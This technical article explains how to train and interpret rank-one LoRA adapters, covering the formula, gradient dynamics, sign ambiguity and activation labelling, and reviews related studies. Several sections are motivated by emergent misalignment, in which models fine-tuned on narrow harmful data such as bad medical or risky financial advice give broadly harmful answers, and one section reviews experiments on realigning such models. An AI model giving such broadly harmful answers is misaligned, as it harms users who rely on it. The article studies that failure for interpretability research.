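# Reading the two vectors of a rank-one LoRA adapter: what the input vector detects and what the output vector writes

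## What a rank-one adapter is and how its two vectors act

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. A rank-one LoRA adapter is the smallest such addition, the product of two vectors, called the A vector (a) and the B vector (b), added to one matrix. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the adapter takes the dot product of a with the matrix's input and adds b to the matrix's output in proportion to the result.

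Some interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, train rank-one adapters on purpose because two vectors are few enough to study one at a time. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put rank-one adapters throughout Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but they closed 73% to 90% of the gap between the original model and a full fine-tune on three reasoning benchmarks. Evidently, a very small change to a model's weights can change its behaviour a lot, so it is worth asking whether anyone can tell from the vectors what changed.

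The question matters more when the behaviour is harmful. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on bad medical advice. If the model then gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well, it shows narrow misalignment, which is harmful behaviour confined to the domain of the fine-tuning data. If it also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine, it shows general misalignment. When the whole fine-tune consists of a few rank-one adapters at different layers, working out which adapters produce the narrow behaviour and which produce the general behaviour requires knowing what a single adapter does.

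### Seven matrices and a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of a residual stream, one long vector per token that starts as the model's stored vector for that token. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its output vector.

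A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens and uses four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose dot products determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix produces the content that moves, and the output matrix turns the resulting mixture into a vector the size of the residual stream. The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and in most recent models has three matrices, called gate, up and down. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual formula, for a model in the style of Llama:

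MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that maps strongly negative numbers to almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Each entry of the vector in brackets is the activation of one neuron.

Models commonly have a normalisation step before each block, as those in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) do. This step divides the stream by the root-mean-square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The block's input therefore depends on the stream's direction at a token but not on its length. To find the direction in the raw stream that a vector a responds to, one has to multiply a by the gains, entry by entry.

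### The formula

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left a weight matrix W as pretraining had made it and added a product BA, in which A has r rows and B has r columns. The number r is the rank. At r = 1, A shrinks to a single row and B to a single column, and the adapted matrix computes

y = Wx + s(a·x)b

Here x is the vector that enters the matrix and y is the vector that comes out. The A vector has as many entries as x, and the B vector has as many as y. The number a·x is the adapter activation. The developer picks the constant scale s before training.

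Hu and colleagues set s = α/r, where α is an adjustable constant. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, showed that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks, and proposed the rank-stabilised scale s = α/√r. Both scales equal α at rank one, but the choice matters when comparing a rank-one adapter with a larger one. At rank 64, the same α gives a scale of α/64 under the first rule and α/8 under the second.

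A toy case with three-entry vectors illustrates the formula, with a = (1, 0, −1), b = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and s = 2.

- The input (2, 1, 0) has a·x = 2, so the adapter adds 2 × 2 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0, 2, 2).
- The input (0, 1, 2) has a·x = −2, and the adapter adds (0, −2, −2).
- The input (5, 7, 5) has a·x = 0, and the adapter adds nothing, large as the input is.

The addition is always a multiple of b, and the input sets only its size and sign. The middle entry of the input has no effect because a has a zero there. As a matrix, the change s·b·aᵀ has the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −1). Every row is a multiple of a and every column is a multiple of b, which is what "rank one" means.

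Real adapters work the same way but have longer vectors. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on the up matrix of one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Each adapter has 5,120 entries in a and 17,408 in b, for a total of 22,528 trainable numbers, compared with about 89 million numbers in the matrix itself.

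### Probe, steering vector, neuron

Three more familiar objects each resemble part of this formula, and much of the talk about adapters borrows from them.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of a model's internal activations with a fixed vector and compares the result with a cut-off. The quantity a·x is the same kind of dot product, but researchers fit a probe to labelled examples, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives the vector a no labels and shapes it only through its effect on the model's output. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained one set of adapters to mark each token of a summary as faithful or corrupted, and another by ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries. They measured how well the A side alone separated the two kinds of token, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and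 1 is perfect. On the model Qwen3-8B, the adapters with token labels averaged 0.75 and the ordinary ones 0.63. These were rank-four adapters, with four A vectors per matrix, so a single vector might do worse. The A side from ordinary fine-tuning was a rather poor probe for this distinction, though it may have been a good probe for something nobody labelled.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. It is commonly computed by taking the average activation on texts that express a concept and subtracting the average on texts that do not. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this with 48 texts of each kind. The B vector acts similarly, except that its strength varies from token to token with a·x. If a·x hardly varied, the adapter would amount to plain steering. Huang and colleagues describe LoRA as conditional steering, with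 A supplying the condition and B the steering vectors. Their algebra is right, but the two equations they compare differ slightly. Conditional steering measures and modifies the same vector h, while a LoRA layer measures h and modifies Wh, which can belong to a different space.

A rank-one adapter is probably most similar to an MLP neuron, which has input weights and an output direction much like a and b, but the adapter has no threshold. In a gated MLP, a neuron adds almost nothing when its gate input is strongly negative, because its SiLU term drops to almost zero. An adapter adds b in proportion to a·x, so when a·x is negative it adds b reversed. Ward and colleagues compared their adapters with neurons of the original model and found that the two responded to a single clear theme about equally often, as judged by another language model. So the missing threshold does not seem to make adapters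 harder to label than neurons. But a label based only on positive values of a·x leaves out what the adapter does when a·x is negative.

### Which space each vector belongs to

For any one of the seven matrices, a can read directly from the residual stream or b can write directly to it, but not both. The table follows *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), which sorts the matrices by whether their input or output side touches the stream.

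| Adapted matrix | What a reads | Where b belongs | How b affects the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Normalised residual stream | Query or key space | Only by changing which tokens attend to which |
| Value | Normalised residual stream | Value space | After attention has mixed tokens and the output matrix has acted |
| Gate | Normalised residual stream | MLP neurons | Through SiLU, the product with up, then the down matrix |
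| Up | Normalised residual stream | MLP neurons | Through the product with the gate, then the down matrix |
| Attention output | Mixture of values from the attention heads | Residual stream | Directly |
| Down | Neuron activations | Residual stream | Directly |

An adapter on the query matrix adds s(a·x)b to a token's query, which raises that token's attention to earlier tokens whose keys point along b and lowers it for keys that point the other way. This description leaves out that most models also rotate queries and keys according to position, and that Qwen3 normalises them. The vector b never reaches the residual stream in any form, so comparing it with directions in the stream would be a category mistake, even if the two had the same number of entries.

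With the value matrix, b's contribution does reach the residual stream, but possibly at a different token. The adapter responds at one token, attention carries the result to later tokens, and the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Attention-output adapters have the reverse problem. Here a reads a mixture of values from the current and earlier tokens, so a high activation at a full stop may be due entirely to a name ten words earlier.

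Gate and up adapters are harder to follow because the path to the stream bends with the input. For their up-matrix adapters, De Schamphelaere and colleagues write the change to the stream as

(a·x) W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b)

where σ is the gate's activation function, and remark that the input sets only the magnitude of the write. At the up matrix's own output, that is exact. Once the gate has multiplied that output, and so in the neuron activations and in the stream, it is an approximation, since σ(W_gate x) also depends on the input and lets some entries of b through more than others. Their own measurements show roughly how good the approximation is. Over 48 adapters, the actual change in the stream at the triggering token had an average cosine similarity of 0.63, ignoring sign, with W_down b, the direction one gets by leaving the gate out. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means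 unrelated.) In 5,120 dimensions 0.63 is far above chance. It is also well short of 1.

A down-matrix adapter comes closest to the steering picture because its b is a direction in the residual stream. Its a is a set of weights on neurons, and no single vector in the stream can stand in for it because SiLU and the gate-times-up product lie between the two. Each entry of a neuron-side vector belongs to one neuron, so it makes sense to ask which entries are largest in a on a down matrix, or in b on a gate or up matrix. The individual entries of a stream vector have no meaning of their own because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour.

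The table assumes the standard layout, but several model families depart from it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 moves normalisation from the input of each block to its output, so the vector a reads the stream unnormalised, while what b writes on an output or down matrix is normalised before it reaches the stream. Gemma-2 normalises on both sides. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), adding up the blocks' contributions to the stream without the extra normalisation gave a median relative error of 0.94, which fell to less than one part in ten million once that step was included. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two-sided arrangement in a newer model. In the Qwen3.5 design that *ArchSpace* (2026) sets out, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet instead of standard attention, so the table's attention rows apply only to the fourth.

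### Why one vector alone has no sign or length

Multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing b by c leaves s(a·x)b unchanged for every input, so (a, b) and (ca, b/c) are the same adapter. In the toy case, a = (10, 0, −10) with b = (0, 0.05, 0.05) and a = (−1, 0, 1) with b = (0, −0.5, −0.5) both add exactly what the original pair added.

A long A vector therefore doesn't mean the adapter is strong, and a raw activation of 40 in one adapter isn't necessarily stronger than an activation of 4 in another. The product of s and the two lengths stays fixed, and in the toy case it is 2 × √2 × √0.5 = 2. The simplest remedy is to rescale both vectors to length one and report that product separately as the adapter's strength.

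The sign causes more trouble, because the wrong one can reverse a reading. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 32 of their adapters to produce set words after a trigger word such as "Norway", then had a second model write text to match each A vector. The trigger was named in 69% of the texts when they used the better sign for each adapter, and in 35% when they pooled both signs. They chose the better sign by looking at the right answer, so they call the 69% an upper bound.

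Without a known answer to check against, one can settle the sign by running the adapted model on real text and checking whether a·x is positive or negative at the tokens of interest. If it is negative, flipping both vectors makes b the direction the adapter adds at those tokens. Signs also matter when comparing training runs. Two b vectors with a cosine of −0.9 may belong to nearly identical adapters, and averaging b vectors before matching their signs can cancel out the direction they share.

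## Training an adapter that can be read

The contents of the trained vectors a and b depend on the gradients they received during training. For a rank-one adapter, the gradient for each vector can be written in one line. Anyone training an adapter in order to study it can use these two formulas to choose the matrix, the scale and the data.

### What pushes each vector

Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix's output at token t, meaning the direction in which a change to that output would raise the loss fastest. The output is Wx_t + s(a·x_t)b. Changing b by a small δb changes the output by s(a·x_t)δb, and so changes the loss by s(a·x_t)(g_t·δb). Changing a by δa changes the output by s(δa·x_t)b and the loss by s(b·g_t)(x_t·δa). Summing over tokens gives

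gradient for b = s Σ (a·x_t) g_t

gradient for a = s Σ (b·g_t) x_t

Each training step moves each vector against its gradient. Where a·x_t is positive, b moves towards −g_t, the output change that would lower the loss at that token. The vector a moves towards x_t where adding b lowers the loss (b·g_t is negative) and away from x_t where adding b raises it. Apart from its starting value, a becomes a sum of inputs, each weighted by how much adding b lowered the loss there, so a can come to act as a detector without anyone labelling tokens.

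The sum covers more tokens than the loss does. Developers often compute the loss only on the model's answers. But attention lets the question influence the answer, so g_t is usually nonzero at the question's tokens too, except near the very end of the model. A high activation on a question therefore doesn't mean something went wrong in training.

The vector a also picks up directions that inputs share largely regardless of the dataset. Ruscio and Thompson measured this effect on the query and key matrices of a small model, Pythia-410M, which they trained without adapters. The 50 directions in which the inputs varied most received 7.6 to 10 times the share of the gradient that a random orientation would give them. This range barely changed (7.9 to 9.8) when they paired each g_t with the input of some other token, which breaks any link between where a change helps and what the input was. Adam,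 an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, reduced the concentration in the actual steps to between 3.1 and 5.9. Part of a trained adapter's a vector is probably generic in this way, and an adapter trained on harmless data would have it too.

### The random start

Normally b starts at zero, so the adapter adds nothing at first, and a starts with small random entries. The gradient for a has b as a factor, so it is zero at the first step and only b changes.

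In a small example, an adapter has s = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and an output with one entry. At one token the input x is (1, 3), and raising the output would lower the loss, so g = −1. If a starts at (0.5, −0.1), then a·x = 0.2, the gradient for b is −0.2, and b moves from 0 to 0.02. On the second step the gradient for a is 0.02 × (−1) × (1, 3), and a moves by (0.002, 0.006), much less than b did. Had a started at (−0.5, 0.1), both vectors would have moved the opposite way and the adapter would have done the same thing, so the sign that makes readings awkward depends largely on the random start.

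If G = Σ g_t x_tᵀ is the gradient of the whole matrix in full fine-tuning, the gradients for b and a are sGa and sGᵀb. With a learning rate η and a starting vector a₀, the first change to the weights is −ηs²Ga₀a₀ᵀ. This is a full fine-tuning step passed through the filter a₀a₀ᵀ, which at rank one keeps only one direction out of thousands. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) derives the general version and shows that the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grows at each step by a term that depends on how far the filter is from the identity matrix.

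The first movement of a then lies along GᵀGa₀. If G stays roughly constant, repeating these steps pulls the learned part of a towards the input direction that G amplifies most. Adapters with different random starts should therefore have similar learned parts, up to sign, even when the full a vectors look unrelated.

The learned part of a may be smaller than its starting value. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) gives a lemma that A is almost frozen compared with B, under plain gradient descent and a limit on the accumulated gradient. The argument is weaker for Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient. Even with Adam, the change can be small. With 5,120 inputs, a typical starting entry of a is about 1/√5120, or 0.014. At a learning rate of 0.00002, 700 Adam steps would move an entry by roughly 0.014 if every step went the same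 way, and usually by less.

Measurements on larger adapters point the same way. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, split the adapter's output into the part that passes through the initial A and the part that passes through what A learned. For rank one the split is

a·x = a₀·x + (a − a₀)·x

After three passes over 10,000 maths problems, the random part had 117% of the output's energy (its squared size) in each of two Llama models, and the learned part had 5% in one and 8% in the other. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two parts partly cancelled. The random part still had some use, since B had learned to work with it. But looking up which tokens gave these adapters high activations would mostly have shown what a random vector responds to.

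Liao and Yu used ranks of four and above, where B can combine several random measurements. A single random measurement is less useful, so the learned share of a may well be larger at rank one. Saving a₀ before the first training step makes it possible to compute this share for any adapter, by subtracting a₀ from the trained a before any rescaling of a to length one.

Starting with a smaller random vector leaves less of the random part after training. Liao and Yu tried entries of typical size 1/n instead of 1/√n for n inputs, which is 64 times smaller when n is 4,096. The random part fell to between 1.5% and 3.1% of the energy, and the learned part rose to between 86% and 90%. Over five runs at an ordinary scale, accuracy was 76.4% with either start. The smaller start slowed learning in some settings. With one shared learning rate of 0.0003, it scored 51.5%, compared with 57.8% for the larger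 start. Liao and Yu wanted stable training rather than readable vectors, but I expect their start to help with both.

### Whether a has to learn anything

In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) argued that a random, untrained A should do nearly as well as a trained one. Freezing A limits which input features the adapter can use, while freezing B limits what it can write. Inputs are often redundant, so losing some of their features does less harm than losing most of the possible outputs. For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues proved that when the dimension is much larger than the rank, training only B almost always fits at least as well as training only A. If the number of dimensions the inputs span is no larger than the adapter's rank, a random A loses no information about them.

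At rank one, that last condition would require every input to lie on a single line. If a is frozen, b is multiplied at each token by a single number that depends on a random direction, so the case for leaving a untrained is weakest for rank-one adapters, which are the easiest to study. The experiments used ranks from 8 to 64, and some of the differences between training A, B or both were small. On a general knowledge test, Llama-2-7B scored 45.4% after training only B at rank 32, 44.5% after training only A, and 44.8% after training both.

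Later theoretical papers disagree about whether freezing A does harm. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) analyses LoRA with a theory in which weights barely move during training, so A should stay constant anyway and freezing it does no harm. *HRP* (2025) analyses the solution reached at the end of training, and concludes that with a frozen random factor this solution is arbitrary and its loss is high on average.

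Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth ran the most relevant experiments, which go down to rank one, in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-1B to rewrite the names in a sentence as a fixed data structure. At rank 2, the model got the format right 77% to 78% of the time with A frozen, 58% to 65% with B frozen, and 80% with both trained. At rank one, the advantage of freezing A over freezing B reached 30 points. The frozen vectors in these runs came from the original weights, but a random frozen A also beat a frozen B, by 10 to 18 points across two tasks.

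Freezing A had a drawback that the main scores don't show. On sentences with two names, which the training data lacked, one version with A frozen got the format right 5% of the time, against 34% with B frozen. On a question-answering task, the version with A frozen lost its lead after four times as much training, mostly because it got worse. The main experiments also adapted seven matrices in every layer, 196 in one of the models, so the model could combine hundreds of random measurements, whereas a single rank-one adapter provides only one.

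A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that the input vector *a* is meaningful. A direct check is to train a second adapter from the same initialization with *a* frozen. If the behaviour is just as strong and appears on the same prompts, the learned part of *a* was not needed to produce it, and interpreting *a* will explain little about the behaviour.

### Matrix and layers

The choice of matrix decides which vector connects directly to the residual stream and is therefore easier to read. This is b on a down or attention-output matrix and a on the others. The matrix also needs to train well, which makes Ruscio and Thompson's comparison useful. They applied LoRA to one group of matrices at a time, with ranks chosen to keep the number of trainable parameters equal, and measured how far the loss fell on held-out examples. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises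 when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing.

| Adapted matrices | Fall in loss (nats) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key ("read-only") | 0.205 | +0.4% to +0.5% |
| Attention output and down ("write-only") | 0.244 | −0.3% |
| Value and MLP input ("internal-only") | 0.250 | −0.5% to −0.6% |
| All of these | 0.248 | −0.5% |

Only the query and key adapters did worse, achieving 83% of the gain from adapting everything. Choosing a down matrix so that b can be read directly should raise the loss only slightly. The experiment used two random seeds and no behavioural test, so a particular behaviour could still be easier to train in one place than another. The write-only updates were only about 15% more aligned than chance with the directions that most affect the model's word scores, so a readable b does not necessarily point toward particular words.

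A single adapter in a single layer changes the model only through one number per token, and setting the adapter's output to zero restores the original model exactly. Adding adapters in other layers makes each one harder to interpret alone. The a vector of a later adapter acts on a stream that earlier b vectors have already altered, and each g_t depends on what the other adapters do, so two adapters can jointly produce one effect or cancel each other. Testing whether different layers do different things, such as producing narrow or general misalignment, still requires several adapters, ideally with single-adapter runs at the same layers for comparison.

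### Scale

A single adapter usually needs a large scale s to change behaviour much. At s = 256, a change of 0.01 in an entry of the output vector b becomes 2.56. The scale also multiplies the response from the random initialization of the input vector a, so increasing s does not make a any cleaner.

Liao and Yu raised the scale while holding the learning rates fixed. With the standard start, accuracy on arithmetic peaked at 76.4% at a scale of 3 and fell to 72.0% at 12. With the small start, it was still 77.3% at 12. Retuning the learning rate for B recovered much of the lost accuracy, so large scales can work. In their formula, the learning rate for B multiplies both the random and learned parts, while the learning rate for A multiplies only the learned part. Common advice is to give B the higher rate, but raising the rate for A instead might make a easier to read. This has not been tested.

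### Data, and a warning from repeated realignment

During training, the input vector a accumulates inputs from positions where adding the output vector b lowers the loss. It therefore also picks up anything that reliably accompanies the behaviour in the training data, including formatting, topic, length, and even the wording of the target output when it appears in the training sentences. The best protection is a benign dataset that uses the same questions, has answers of the same length and style, and differs only in the behaviour under study.

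Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how easily a match can fail. They started from 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers in three phases, ordered either risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe. One set of runs used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure emergent misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model grade them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored under 30 out of 100 for alignment and over 50 for coherence.

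In the first version of Rao and colleagues' data, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment rose sharply when risky training began, fell sharply within 40 examples in the safe phase, and did not return with further risky training, so realignment seemed quick and lasting. After they noticed the difference in length and matched the answers, a realigned model could become misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. If someone had compared a risky adapter with a safe one from the first version of the data, some of the difference between the vectors might have reflected only answer length.

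They also tracked how the vectors turned during training. At each step t, they subtracted the current vector from the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine between the two differences. A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, and one that doubles back gives +1. They left out steps where the vector had hardly moved. The measure uses only differences, so the random initial value of a cancels out.

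Rao and colleagues followed up work by Turner and colleagues, which they describe as finding a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. They saw a spike near step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't recur in the safe phase or the second risky phase. Instead, both vectors showed irregular waves that grew larger from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues concluded that such signatures do not consistently track misalignment.

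That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The spike comes from the rank-one run and the misalignment scores come from the rank-32 run, so they are not directly comparable. The missing spike in the second risky phase is also ambiguous. If those curves come from the runs with unequal answer lengths, the model did not become misaligned again in that phase, so even a signature that tracked misalignment would have been absent. At the least, detecting a turn in the vectors does not replace testing behaviour at the same checkpoint.

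### What to save

The initial vectors take little space to store, about 90 kilobytes for an up-matrix adapter on Qwen3.6-27B. In a run with several phases, the vectors at each change of phase are worth saving too, because subtracting the vectors at the start of a phase from those at its end isolates what that phase added.

Several seeds are needed because a single run can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the random initialization. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with different initializations and on different tasks. The B matrices were similar only when the task was the same, while the A matrices were similar only when the initialization was the same, even across different tasks. So two adapters trained from the same seed on medical and financial advice could have very similar a vectors even if they had learned nothing in common.

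A workable design trains adapters on the harmful dataset and its benign match using the same few seeds. Within each dataset, b should agree across seeds once the signs are matched, and so should a − a₀ if training has found a consistent input direction. Two adapters trained with the same seed, one on each dataset, have the same random start, so they differ mainly because of the data. Anything that appears in both, such as the generic input directions that Ruscio and Thompson measured, is unlikely to explain the harmful behaviour.

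## Reading the A vector from its activation at each token

When the adapter's input is the residual stream, the individual entries of a have no meaning of their own, so inspecting all 5,120 of them doesn't reveal what a detects. The adapter activation a·x is easier to study because it is a single number for each token of any text. Reading a means finding the tokens where this number is extreme, describing what they have in common, and checking whether the description predicts the activation on new text.

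### Recording, sorting and describing

1. **Record.** Run the adapted model over a corpus and save a·x at every token. LoRA code normally stores a and b separately, so a·x is simply the output of the first matrix. The recording should come from the adapted model, because adapters in earlier layers change the x that later ones receive.
2. **Rescale.** Multiply each activation by s and by the length of b. The result is the signed length of what the adapter adds to the matrix's output, which can be compared across adapters.
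3. **Sort.** Collect the tokens with the most positive values and those with the most negative values in two separate lists, each token with some text around it. Allow only one or two tokens per document, or a single repetitive document may fill a list. Draw a third list at random from everything in between.
4. **Describe.** Write a short description of each end, by hand or with a language model.
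5. **Test.** Take text that played no part in the earlier steps, give a second reader the description, and ask which passages have extreme activations.

Keeping the positive and negative ends apart matters because a negative activation adds b with its sign reversed. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a similar case in a small OpenAI model of Python code, where positive and negative activations both carry meaning. One neuron's top positive activations were on the keyword "for", and its top negative activations were on the function "sorted". A single label would have been wrong or useless, so their tool shows the two lists side by side and labels each separately.

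The test in step 5 needs wrong answers that are hard to rule out. If the description is "the word Wait", random passages without the word are too easy. Better wrong answers contain "Wait" but have a low activation, or have a high activation but don't contain the word.

It also helps to run the whole procedure on the random starting vector a₀ and on the learned part, a − a₀. In the larger adapters that Liao and Yu measured, most of the output's energy came from the random part. If the description of a₀ predicts as well as the description of a, then the description of a is weak evidence of what training did.

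### Text from inside and outside the training data

Suppose an adapter trained on bad medical advice has its highest activations on drug doses. The adapter may be responding to the doses themselves, the medical topic, the presence of advice, the harm in that advice, or the fact that an assistant is answering. More training text won't separate these possibilities because the features always occur together there, but other kinds of text can. Correct medical answers keep the topic without the harm, bad financial advice is harmful but not medical, and a pharmacology textbook mentions doses without advising anyone.

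A general corpus may contain few examples of whatever a detects. Lin and colleagues had a similar mismatch with the Python model. Existing code datasets contained comments, variable names and strings with words that were not in the model's training data, and the top activations on them were uninterpretable. Simplifying the code gave clearer results. They also had to rewrite the prompt for the labelling model, which had been returning generic explanations such as "snippets of code". A labelling model given only medical answers will probably label most adapters "medical advice", unless it is prompted to identify what distinguishes the high-activation tokens from other tokens in the same answers.

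Finding rare triggers takes a lot of text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched up to 10 million passages of 32 tokens each, and also tried having a model generate text to match the vector. It is best to list the most extreme tokens separately for each corpus, with activations on the same scale, because a pooled list may come entirely from one corpus. If the activation is about equally high on every corpus, the adapter may be adding a nearly constant amount of b everywhere. Subtracting the average input is a way to check this.

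### What 448 adapters responded to

Ward and colleagues applied the recording and labelling steps to rank-one adapters on each of the seven matrices in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 192 MLP adapters and 256 attention adapters give 448 activations at every token. They trained the adapters together for five passes over the 1,000 worked solutions, roughly 10 million tokens in all, and fine-tuned the full model for comparison.

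| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tune | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares in the last column are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and the three scores on it are 7, 15 and 18 right answers. One more or one fewer for the adapters would move the share by 9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the full fine-tune gained only 20 right answers. Still, the adapters improved the score on all three benchmarks, and by a lot on AIME, so they are worth interpreting.

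To label the adapters, Ward and colleagues recorded the activations over the whole training set and took the 64 contexts with the highest activation for each adapter. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, described in at most ten words what these contexts had in common and graded its description. The top grade was for a specific description that clearly fit every example, the middle grade for a broad or noisy one that still fit them all, and the bottom grade for a mixture. They did the same for the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the original model, 3,840 in all.

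About 22% of the adapters received the top grade, compared with about 20% of the neurons, and about half of the adapters were mixtures. Ward and colleagues consider this a good result because other researchers have made practical use of neurons that are no easier to label. Still, nearly four out of five A vectors had no clean description, so someone who trains a single adapter will probably not find a clean description for it.

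The adapters and neurons differed more in what they responded to. The adapters were active more often than the neurons on answers and solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols, and phrases a reasoning model uses to comment on its own progress. Both groups processed the same text, so the choice of corpus alone can't explain the difference.

Ward and colleagues say they cherry-picked their published examples. One of these adapters is consistently active on the word "Wait", which R1 often writes when it is about to reconsider a step, and on the surrounding commas and full stops. Another is active on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

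The label "Wait" adapter could describe an adapter that is active on the word "Wait" itself or on the full stop before it, and only the activation at each token can show which. The difference matters because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. An adapter that is active on the full stop can make "Wait" more likely to come next, while one that is active on "Wait" can only change what follows, perhaps by making the model more likely to look for an error.

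### What such labels leave out

The top 64 contexts out of 10 million tokens are about six tokens per million. A neuron or an SAE feature is close to zero on many tokens, so its highest activations may represent a fair part of what it does. An adapter, however, adds some multiple of b at almost every token, so its label could be accurate for the top 64 contexts and still miss most of its effect on the model.

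Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, measured how much worse feature descriptions perform at less extreme activations. They trained a different kind of adapter to imitate how reasoning training had changed the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model. It has 8,192 features per layer, each with an input vector and an output vector, much like a rank-one adapter. Each feature also has a threshold, and training pushes most features to zero at most tokens. They collected examples from about 37 million tokens of held-out reasoning text and tested whether a description let a language model recognise new text that activates the feature.

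On the top examples, the feature descriptions scored 0.82 to 0.84, where chance is 0.50. Descriptions of neurons scored 0.80 on their top examples. On examples drawn evenly from all the text where the feature was active, the feature descriptions scored only 0.69 to 0.73. The drop would probably be larger for a description of a rank-one adapter, which has no threshold.

Ward and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. They had the same model write each description and grade it on the same 64 examples, all from the adapters' training data. The grade shows only whether the model judged that its own description fit those examples, not whether the description predicts the activation on other reasoning problems or on ordinary text. Ward and colleagues also suspect that model-written labels often miss what a feature does.

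A smaller problem is that the labelling prompt gives activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, which excludes negative values, although the published displays use separate colours for the two signs. If the labelling model was given absolute values, an adapter with one clear theme for positive activations and another for negative ones would have looked like a mixture. If it was given only positive values, the labels don't cover the negative activations. Labelling positive and negative activations separately might therefore raise the 22%.

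A comparison with random vectors is also missing. Neurons are a sensible baseline for how readable a model's parts are, but they don't show how often the labelling model would give an untrained vector its top score. Running the random starting vectors through the same prompts would measure this.

Even a fair set of labels may describe the dataset more than the behaviour of interest. Hu, Ward and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of their features. About 48% were of a kind found in any language model, such as those for punctuation or common words, and 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning habits. Similarly, many of the labels for an adapter trained on bad medical advice might describe ordinary medicine.

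### An autoencoder over all the activations

Half of the adapters may have looked mixed because several themes share each adapter's A vector. To separate them, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its input was all 448 adapter activations at a token. The dictionary had 3,584 entries, eight times the size of the input, and about 2,000 remained after they removed those that were never used. The SAE could use an average of 16 entries per token.

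The labelling model gave 62% of these features its top grade and 22% the middle grade. It rated the other 16% as mixed, compared with about half of the single adapters. One feature is active on "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, another on "is" when it introduces a mathematical definition, and others on the formula for the volume of a sphere and on "closed" in its topological sense.

Some of this improvement comes from the SAE's sparsity. With only 16 features active per token, most features are zero on most text, and a rarely active feature is easier to describe. The limits of the labels also apply here, because the examples again came from the training data.

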